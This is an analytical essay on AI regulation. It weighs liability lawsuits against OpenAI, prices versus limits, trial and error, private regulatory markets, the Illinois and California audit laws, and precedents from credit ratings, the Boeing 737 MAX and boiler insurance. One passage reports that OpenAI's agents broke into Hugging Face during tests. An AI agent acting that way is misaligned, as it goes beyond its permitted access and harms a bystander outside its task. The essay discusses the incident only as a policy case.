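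On 14 October, Iowa, Arizona, Idaho and five other states filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that the company hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

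State lawsuits partly solve the problem of people and companies that cause harm but are never sued. A thousand people who each received slightly harmful advice would probably not sue, but an attorney general can bring one case about all of them. The state still has to show what the chatbot did and whether OpenAI misled people about it.

Large companies can also pay for a lot of harm. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. A start-up that puts a chatbot on a pharmacy's website could pay only a tiny fraction of that, and someone running an open-weight model at home even less. Even the largest developers couldn't pay for the worst disasters. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could cause a pandemic costing $10 trillion. It could pay for 1 per cent of the harm, and if care followed the formula in the bookshop example, it would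 take about a tenth of the right amount of care.

The suits may also lead to something like regulation. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026), the states want court-ordered safeguards as well as financial penalties. Such a safeguard is a design standard for one company. Meta's new safety measures also applied only to Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI now says it wants policies that cover the whole industry. A company that has to pay for safeguards gains if its rivals have to pay too, so successful lawsuits can lead defendants to support a uniform rule.

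Courts also judge old versions of a product. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that it is far from clear the current version is less dangerous.

The October suits also cover OpenAI's agents that broke into other companies. Consumer protection law is an awkward way to make OpenAI pay for that harm, because Hugging Face was a bystander, not a deceived customer. The states argue instead that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tested its products. Even if they win, the penalties needn't match what the break-in cost Hugging Face.

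According to the Iowa Attorney General, a coalition of attorneys general led by Iowa responded to the break-in by asking OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop all the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed that it could run them in a controlled way. This request is closer to licensing than an ordinary suit for damages is, because it puts the burden of proof on the company before any further harm occurs.

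Bronwyn Howell, a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, prefers law that acts after harm occurs. In *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), she argues that developers already have good reasons to avoid releasing harmful products, and points out that Stanford researchers counted only 123 AI incidents in 2023, a tiny share of all uses. But a low count of incidents, even if complete, does not show who paid for them. The bookshop example depends on the share of the harm that deployers expect to pay for.

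Howell also wonders whether rules that only rich companies can afford to follow serve as a hidden insurance fund, by ensuring that whoever causes an accident can pay for it. She worries that this puts all the risk on a few firms, and suggests that society might bear some of it, since society shares the benefits of AI. Shavell's analysis gives reason for caution about both ideas. Keeping out poorer firms improves the incentives of those that remain, but loses whatever the excluded firms would have invented. If society paid for half the harm, deployers would take less care, just as they do when half of all accidents lead to no suit.

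### Weitzman's choice between a price and a limit

Under liability, a firm pays after an accident. A regulator could instead set a price in advance, such as a charge on each unit of smoke, and let firms decide how much to emit. This seems to use local knowledge without waiting for accidents. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a price does better than a fixed limit. Weitzman accepted Hayek's premise and cited him when explaining why a central authority can't know a firm's costs in a fast-moving world.

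Suppose a regulator wants a smelter to clean its smoke. It can order the smelter to clean a certain quantity, or it can offer a price for each unit cleaned. (A charge on each unit left dirty would have the same effect.) If the regulator knew the smelter's costs, the two methods would give the same result. It doesn't know them, but has to choose anyway and live with its choice for some time. Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of the price over the fixed quantity is:

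Δ = *σ*²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²)

- *σ*² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, which is the cost of cleaning one more unit.
- *C*″ is how much marginal cost rises with each unit cleaned.
- *B*″ is how much the benefit of one more unit changes with each unit cleaned. It is negative, because cleaning very dirty air does more good than cleaning air that is nearly pure.

The price does better when Δ is positive, and the fixed quantity does better when Δ is negative. With *σ*² = 100 and *C*″ = 1, a *B*″ of −4 gives Δ = 100 × (−3) / 2 = −150, so the regulator should fix the quantity. If *B*″ is −0.25 instead, Δ = 100 × 0.75 / 2 = +37.5, so the regulator should set a price.

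Suppose each unit turns out to cost 10 more to clean than the regulator expected. A smelter facing a price then cleans ten fewer units. Cleaning them would have cost between 0 and 10 more than the price, or 5 more on average, so dropping them saves 50. But each uncleaned unit does more harm as the air gets dirtier. With *B*″ at −4, the last unit dropped would have been worth 40 more than the price, and the average one 20 more, so the extra harm is 200 and the price does worse than the uniform rule by 150. With *B*″ at −0.25, the extra harm is only 12.5, and the price does better by 37.5.

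A price therefore makes good use of what the smelter knows about its costs, but it allows the amount of pollution to vary. When damage rises steeply with pollution, the harm from that variation outweighs the savings from using the smelter's knowledge. Weitzman's clearest example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes is inefficient, because some could do it more cheaply than others. But if the government only offers a price for flights, it may get too few planes, and people may die.

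The result is more favourable to Hayek when there are many firms whose costs vary independently, because one firm's shortfall tends to offset another's excess. In the steep case with *n* smelters, Δ becomes 50 − 200/*n*, which is zero for four firms and 49.8 for a thousand. If all the firms' costs rise together, Δ stays at −150 however many firms there are. This can happen even to a thousand pharmacies with different customers if they all use the same AI model, because an unexpected difficulty in making it safe will raise costs for all of them at once.

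Weitzman compared two instruments that an authority might use, setting a price and setting a quantity. He points out that choosing the right price takes just as much information as choosing the right quantity. His result is therefore not a criticism of the market for tin, where nobody sets the price, but it does apply to proposals to tax dangerous AI instead of limiting it.

The formula fits AI badly, partly because it needs something that a regulator can measure and that is closely related to harm. Regulators can count the computing operations used to train a model, but two models trained with the same number may differ greatly in danger, and nobody has a unit of safety. Weitzman foresaw a similar problem with mines that leak pollution into the ground. Measuring the leak is nearly impossible, while checking whether the mine has installed the right equipment is easy, so a price on the pollution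 is at a disadvantage from the start. Similarly, a regulator can check whether a developer ran a required test much more easily than it can measure how much danger remains.

The formula also assumes that surprises about cost are unrelated to surprises about benefit. With AI the two may well be positively correlated, because a more capable model could be both harder to make safe and more harmful if it isn't. A firm facing a fixed price would then cut back on safety when safety mattered most. Weitzman corrects for this by subtracting the covariance of the two surprises, divided by *C*″, from the price's advantage. With a covariance of 50, that advantage in the mild case falls from 37.5 to −12.5, so the fixed quantity does better even though damage rises slowly.

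Finally, the formula requires probabilities that may not exist for AI. In *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, Hill (2024) reworked the comparison for climate policy, where the evidence doesn't justify any single set of probabilities. Hill found that when it is severely uncertain how quickly marginal costs rise, well-chosen limits do strictly better than the best tax. Developers' costs of making advanced models safe are probably at least as uncertain, which strengthens the case for limits. But the result assumes that the regulator chooses the limit well, which requires some idea of how damage grows.

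### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky doubted that regulators usually have such knowledge. *Searching for Safety* (Wildavsky, 1988) argues that societies become safer mainly by taking risks and learning from what goes wrong. Wildavsky contrasts *anticipation*, which means preventing harm before it happens, usually through central rules, with *resilience*, which means building the ability to recover from harm and learn from it, usually through many separate trials. This extends Hayek's argument about competition as a discovery procedure to safety.

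Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation requires an authority to know what harm to expect, how probable it is, and what would prevent it without making things worse. Resilience instead requires general resources that help with almost any problem, such as wealth, communications and skilled people. A hospital with spare beds and experienced nurses can cope with many accidents that nobody predicted.

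Wildavsky had set out the argument in a 1979 letter, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) rejects the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. The steam engine would never have met that demand. Early versions of a technology are rarely reliable, and they improve because people find the faults by using them. Preventing trials also leaves existing dangers in place. If a regulator had banned every sepsis alarm until someone proved that it worked everywhere, Epic might never have learned enough to build its better second version.

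Another part of the case is that wealth makes people safer. *Risk and Safety* cites an estimate that, for a 45-year-old factory worker, a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from the workplace. A rule that slows economic growth could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents. In an otherwise admiring review of *Searching for Safety*, Katzman (1988) accepts that wealth makes people safer on average, but not that every small increase does. For example, people in Utah were poorer than people in Nevada but lived much longer. So a safety standard that makes AI slightly more expensive doesn't necessarily cause deaths.

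The sociologist James Short raised a more serious objection in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990). Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms for society as a whole and gives little attention to how they are distributed, even though the people hurt by the errors may not be those who gain from the trials. Short also doubts that companies' short-term interests favour the kind of trial and error that makes people safer. The clinic with limited assets, for example, could learn from its accidents how to prevent them, but it would have little financial reason to spend more than 3 on prevention.

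Wildavsky's view of the courts makes this harder to answer. He approved of the older law of accidents, under which victims generally had to show that someone was at fault. He objected when American courts moved towards *strict liability*, which makes people pay for harm even if they were careful, because he thought it led doctors to order needless tests and firms to withhold new products. But in Shavell's model, anyone sued has to pay even if they were careful, and this strict liability produced the ideal total of 18. An opponent of AI standards can't comfortably rely on both Wildavsky's criticism of strict liability and the claim that liability will make deployers pay for the harm they cause.

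### Harm that nobody can undo

Trial and error works only if people can learn from the errors. Suppose developers release ten advanced models a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster from which society can't recover. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. People would study a recoverable disaster and make later releases safer, but they couldn't use the lessons of this one. Liability also fails, because no court would be left to award damages and the developer couldn't pay them.

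The objection has to be about harm that is irreversible for society as a whole, because every death is irreversible and a rule against all irreversible harm would forbid cars and most surgery. Idaho's complaint against OpenAI mixes individual and societal harm, listing "lost loved ones" alongside "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Deaths caused by bad medical advice are terrible, but a country can learn from them and make the next chatbot safer, which it couldn't do after its own collapse.

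Wildavsky accepted part of this objection. In *Trial Without Error*, he proposed guarding in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and relying on resilience for the rest. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) write that when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". So Wildavsky's general preference for trial and error isn't an argument against every preventive rule for AI.

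His defence of nuclear power also depended on having many sources of energy, so that a country could turn to others if one failed. He wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry. AI is already closer to that kind of dominance, since thousands of deployers build on a few companies' models. Short makes the related point that a backup system protects people only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. A hospital that keeps a second chatbot in reserve gains little if both run on the same model.

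Many AI dangers are worse than a wrong refund but less serious than the end of civilisation, and some are preceded by warnings. The attack on Hugging Face was one such warning, and both companies could learn from it. If small failures usually come before large ones of the same kind, trial and error can help even with very serious dangers. But developers can't rely on such warnings, because a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen might do no visible harm until one person succeeded.

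Wildavsky would reply that people can imagine endless catastrophes, and that guarding against all of them would use up the resources they need for recovery. *Risk and Safety* also criticises the *precautionary principle*, which holds that officials shouldn't wait for full scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible threats. The Wildavskys object that it assumes precautions do no harm. A delayed AI model might have found a treatment, which would then come too late for patients who die during the delay. These objections are a strong reason to demand evidence that a particular catastrophe is possible and that the proposed rule would make it less likely. They are a weaker reason to wait for certainty before acting, because society can usually end a delay if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

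A preventive limit also has to be set at the right level. If regulators restrict only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a model trained with a tenth of that can already help someone make a pathogen, the limit gives no protection. Testing models directly for that ability would be a better basis for the rule.

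## Private regulators, auditors and other divided arrangements

Deployers usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does, but they may have too little reason to prevent harm to others. Several proposals therefore divide the work between the government, which decides how much safety it wants, and a private body closer to the firms, which works out how to achieve it or checks that the firms have achieved it.

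### How regulatory markets would work

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, of the AI developer Anthropic, have worked on the best-known version since 2019. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments lack the technical skill to turn aims such as fairness or robustness into detailed requirements. Most governments leave the detail to private standards bodies, whose committee members mostly work for the companies that will adopt the standards. This is harmless for screw threads, but how much unequal treatment to accept from a hiring system is a political question that engineers have no mandate to answer. Outsiders may also be unable to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the copies.

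In a *regulatory market*, elected governments would settle the political questions, and private regulators would compete to solve the technical ones:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants in a particular field. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes.
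3. Every firm in the field must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch.
4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and can fine them.
5. The government measures the results and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence if its clients do badly.

Private regulators could use very different methods. To stop facial recognition from working worse for some groups than for others, one regulator might check that the training data represent the whole population. Another might test a sample of the system's decisions, and a third might ask jury-like panels of ordinary people to judge particular cases.

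Under an ordinary performance standard, each firm has to find its own way to reach the result, whereas a specialist private regulator finds one and sells it to many firms. Hadfield and Clark also expect engineers to leave AI companies and start such businesses, bringing what they have learned. This would be a rare way for a regulator to gain tacit knowledge, which no report could contain. However, an engineer who may want the old job back has a reason to be lenient.

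Hadfield and Clark doubt that government engineers would have the incentives to invent good regulatory tools, but they also describe a detailed Chinese government standard for chatbots. It requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. So a state can write a precise performance standard quickly, though Hadfield and Clark say the effect on the systems' quality and cost remains unknown. The regulation behind the standard also requires developers to uphold "core socialist values", so a high score partly measures political obedience.

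### What the fee would reflect

A private regulator's fee is a price, and like the price of tin, it lets people use somebody else's discovery without understanding it. Suppose the government requires that medical chatbots miss no more than 5 per cent of emergencies. One licensed regulator charges the pharmacy chain $20,000 a year and makes it employ a reviewer for another $60,000. A second charges $45,000 for software that does the reviewer's job equally well. The chain saves $35,000 a year by choosing the second, and the first has to improve its method or lose clients. Neither the chain nor the government needs to know how the software works.

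Now suppose a third regulator charges $10,000 and demands almost nothing, and its clients' chatbots miss 15 per cent of emergencies. The chain saves even more. A low fee may mean that a regulator has found a cheap way to protect patients, or that it isn't protecting them, and the fee alone doesn't show which. The patients who would suffer aren't parties to the contract. Hadfield and Clark accept this, and want regulators to compete on cost and efficiency while the licence guarantees their quality. The fee can therefore convey knowledge of cheap ways to comply, but the government has to measure harm itself.

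Those measurements must also create a serious risk that a lax regulator will lose its licence. Suppose a licence lasts ten years and an honest regulator earns $1 million a year, while a lax one attracts more clients and earns $3 million. If the government has a 10 per cent chance each year of catching the lax regulator and revoking its licence, that regulator will keep its licence for about 6.5 years on average and earn $19.5 million, compared with $10 million for the honest one. The lax regulator earns less on average than the honest one only if its chance of losing the licence is above about 29 per cent a year.

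The government could realistically catch a lax regulator by counting missed emergencies. In a sample of 200 emergencies, the second regulator's clients would miss about 10 and the third's about 30. Catching one is much harder when the disaster has never happened. Hadfield and Clark give the example of private regulators that test whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons. Good and bad regulators would probably both have a record of no attacks until it was too late. Hadfield and Clark would therefore have a government expert group judge whether a regulator's work "warrants high confidence" that attackers can't misuse the model. The government would then be judging methods instead of outcomes, which would require much of the technical expertise it hoped to get from private regulators. Experts can gather this knowledge of what models can do in one place, so Hayek's argument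 is not a strong objection to this arrangement, but the market also contributes less.

Competition between regulators needs a large enough industry. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a field with two or three companies couldn't support it. Five leading laboratories would not be much better. If two private regulators shared them, one would have at most two clients, and losing either could cost it half its income. In a field with 1,000 companies, no single client would matter much, and the government would have to watch only five or ten regulators. Regulatory markets therefore suit makers of products for hospitals, pharmacies and banks better than they suit developers of the most advanced models.

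### Audits in Illinois and verification in California

New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers' safety practices, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

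The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers above the same training and revenue thresholds as in California's SB 53 to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may read unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

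The auditor has to say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, including its requirement that the developer follow its own safety framework. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. Because the audit checks compliance with a management-based standard, a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

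CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* points out that the law doesn't settle who will perform the audits. An auditor must have experience working with specialists in the safety of advanced models, but Illinois has no licensing scheme for auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent.

California did nearly the reverse. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By January 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for designating auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as *independent verification organizations*. These organizations may take payment from the firms they assess, again provided the payment doesn't depend on the result, but no firm has to hire one. A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the agency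 to create a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that firms use to comply with state law.

Illinois will require developers to buy audits, but it won't approve the auditors. California will approve verification organizations, but developers won't have to hire them. A developer could hire a California-approved organization for its Illinois audit, though neither state requires that. Neither law includes the central part of Hadfield and Clark's proposal, in which the government sets an outcome and removes the licences of private regulators that fail to achieve it. California's agency may withdraw a designation for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor work, but the law doesn't require it to count the accidents that a verification organization's clients cause.

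Earlier versions of SB 813 offered developers much more protection from liability than the final law does. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a version that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system if a designated private body had certified the system. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records a clause, later dropped, under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. In Shavell's analysis, liability gives firms an incentive to do more than a minimum standard requires, and either version would have weakened that incentive. The final law keeps it, since an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the outcome.

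However, firms now have less reason to volunteer. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* predicts that companies will opt in for a trusted signal and legal clarity. Fathom sponsored SB 813, but the final law offers little of that clarity. The signal could still be valuable, because a reliable certificate would let a clinic recognise a careful developer's chatbot and pay more for it, which buyers in Akerlof's market could not do. It would help less with dangers to outsiders, because the clinic has little reason to pay for their safety.

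The legislature also heard a version of Hayek's argument. The June version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to set standards for AI audits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set them for medicine, finance, transport and every other field, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists. This is a good argument against relying on seven people, but the expertise it describes is mostly general, and a commission can ask specialists for it. Lawmakers dropped the commission and told the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

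| Measure | Must firms hire an outside checker? | Does the government approve the checker? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | No | Law; audits begin January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | Yes | Law; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | It only registers auditors | Law; registry due by January 2029 |
| Great American AI Act | Yes, twice a year | Yes | Federal discussion draft of June 2026 |

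The federal draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, comes closest to a regulatory market. Its licensed verifiers would judge both whether a developer's framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it, and the government could revoke their licences. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a similar provision.

Other states have been more cautious. Fathom reports that Connecticut's legislature has passed HB 5222, which includes a voluntary pilot programme. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* only ordered a study of whether verification organizations would be feasible, with a report due by 1 November 2026.

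### The credit-rating agencies

Private checkers have failed badly before, and Hadfield and Clark discuss two of the best-known cases. The first is that of credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they were in a similar position to private regulators. American rules restricted many banks, insurers and funds to highly rated bonds, or made other bonds more expensive for them to hold. Bond sellers therefore needed ratings, and for many purposes those ratings had to come from agencies that the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised.

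The rating agencies were well placed to learn about the bonds because they could examine the pool of mortgages behind each one and had specialists to analyse it. But the seller chose the agency and paid the fee. If a bank disliked Moody's preliminary view of its mortgage bonds, it could take them to a rival, as both agencies knew.

According to the commission that Congress set up to investigate the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's revenue from rating mortgage bonds and similar products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. In 2006 Moody's gave its highest grade, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year.

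The agencies erred partly because of the sellers' money, but also because they had little experience with the newer kinds of mortgage and, like many other people, underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. Even an agency with perfect incentives would have made mistakes, but one that loses business by being strict has little reason to look for them. Hadfield and Clark add that the law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors and that government didn't formally oversee them. In 2006, when most of the damage was already done, Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power to supervise the agencies but forbade it to regulate their methods.

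Rating agencies often earned their full fee only if the seller used their rating. Illinois rules out a similar incentive for auditors by forbidding payments that depend on an audit's result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. Because there are so few large developers to work for, an auditor that fails one may lose much of its income without anyone breaking the rule.

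### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes. Outside experts would test advanced models, and the government could block those that weren't safe. But for decades the FAA has authorised some of the manufacturers' own employees to do much of its checking of airliners, because they know the design best.

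When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees belonged to the group that did certification work on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The FAA at first delegated to the group 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the aircraft met safety rules. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far it could move the tail in a single step from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and the crashes killed 346 people.

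Boeing had some of the necessary knowledge. In December 2015 one of its engineers asked in an email whether the 737 MAX was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. But Boeing had strong commercial reasons to make the changes from earlier 737s look small. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA said they perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed.

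Better information didn't immediately change what the FAA did. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash happened three months later. In a regulatory market, too, measuring a bad outcome would achieve nothing if officials hesitated to take away a licence.

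The FAA had delegated such work for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation doesn't always fail. Hadfield and Clark stress that government inspectors had repeatedly reported inadequate oversight before the crashes. They would also make private regulators independent of the firms they check, unlike Boeing's employees. But the rating agencies were separate companies too, and they still faced pressure because their clients could choose which agency to use.

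### Inspectors who had something to lose

Steam boilers are a more encouraging precedent. They exploded often in the nineteenth century, and Hadfield and Clark credit the Franklin Institute, a private scientific society, with making them safer through standards it developed in 1836. But explosions continued, and in April 1865 boilers on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* blew up and more than 1,000 people died. The next year a group of Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sent inspectors to examine the boilers it insured.

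An inspector could find a corroded plate or a stuck safety valve in a particular factory, which is the kind of knowledge Hayek thought a central authority would miss. The insurer had a good reason to use that knowledge, because it had to pay if a boiler it had approved exploded. In an invented example, an explosion costs the insurer $20,000, and a $30 inspection reduces the yearly chance of one from 1 in 250 to 1 in 1,000. The expected loss falls from $80 to $20, so the insurer gains $30 by inspecting. By contrast, a rating agency that approved a bad bond still collected its fee, and investors bore the loss.

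State governments later built on this system. Massachusetts tightened its boiler law after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, and many American states now require regular inspections but let qualified inspectors employed by insurers carry them out. Boiler explosions became rare, but better steel, better designs and the spread of electric motors also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurance.

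Boilers suited this arrangement unusually well. Explosions were common enough for an insurer to estimate their cost, they usually happened one at a time, and they destroyed the owner's own property, which gave the owner a reason to buy cover. Insurance for AI works best under the same conditions, so the boiler precedent is a better argument for inspecting a pharmacy's chatbot than for relying on insurers to prevent a fault shared by thousands of firms.

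Regulators can also improve an auditor's incentives without making the auditor an insurer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement there in an experiment published in 2013. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also polluted less.

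Anthropic's policy framework proposes something similar for AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It suggests government or pooled funding, so that evaluators needn't depend on any one developer. Illinois and California let the firm choose and pay its own checker. Lawmakers could change that fairly easily, but repeating the measurements would be harder. Two technicians can measure the same smoke and compare numbers, while two teams that look for dangerous abilities in a model may use different methods and both miss something.

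### Soft law and many governments

Wood and colleagues would rely more on soft law and private governance. They regard generative AI as the product of decentralised experiments, bottom-up collaboration and evolving norms. They think it has many features of a *knowledge commons*, a body of knowledge that a community shares and looks after. They want to preserve these features while limiting AI's contribution to harmful emergent orders, such as conspiracy networks, election manipulation, racist mobilisation and violent militias.

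Soft law could work well for the hospitals with different pharmacy cover. An association of hospitals could publish a code on checking AI-written discharge letters, revise it within weeks of a bad incident, and let a hospital depart from it for good reason. The hospitals would mostly want to follow the code, and one that ignored it might damage its reputation.

A militia has no wish to follow a voluntary code. Its organisers may know which grievance will move their neighbours, and they can use AI to write a hundred versions of a message, see which ones people share and write more like those. Each organiser responds to local knowledge and feedback, and nobody plans the whole campaign. Order emerges much as Hayek would expect, but the result is terrible. Voluntary codes can reach such groups only through others, such as the company that hosts the model or the platform that carries the messages,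 and a group that runs an open-weight model itself doesn't need a hosting company. Private governance probably needs binding law behind it to address these harms.

The third part of Wood and colleagues' proposal is a federal structure, in which different governments can try different rules. This uses local knowledge, but firms that operate in several places have to comply with each set of rules. Suppose a safety review of a chatbot costs $50,000 and every state requires its own. A pharmacy chain in 12 states pays $600,000, while a competitor in one state pays $50,000 and may decide not to expand. If the states accepted one another's reviews, both would pay $50,000.

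Hadfield and Clark think private regulators could reduce this cost internationally. Each country would keep its own goals and license the regulators it trusted, and a company could hire one licensed in every country where it wanted to sell. Recent state laws include simpler versions of the idea. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law whose requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and California's agency must try to reuse audits firms have already had done for similar purposes.

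Some differences between states cause firms little trouble because a firm can follow the strictest rule everywhere. For example, a developer that meets the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents in New York and Illinois also meets California's longer one. But developers generally release the same model nationwide. If Illinois's audits lead a developer to make its model safer, people in Texas will get the safer model too. This benefits Texas, but it also means that the strictest state partly decides for the others, and that researchers can't compare the two states to learn what the audits achieved.

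States can learn more from one another by trying different rules for deployers. Illinois could require hospitals to test a sepsis alarm on their own patients while Texas did not, even if hospitals in both states used the same software. If both states counted missed cases the same way, they could find out within a few years whether the requirement had helped.
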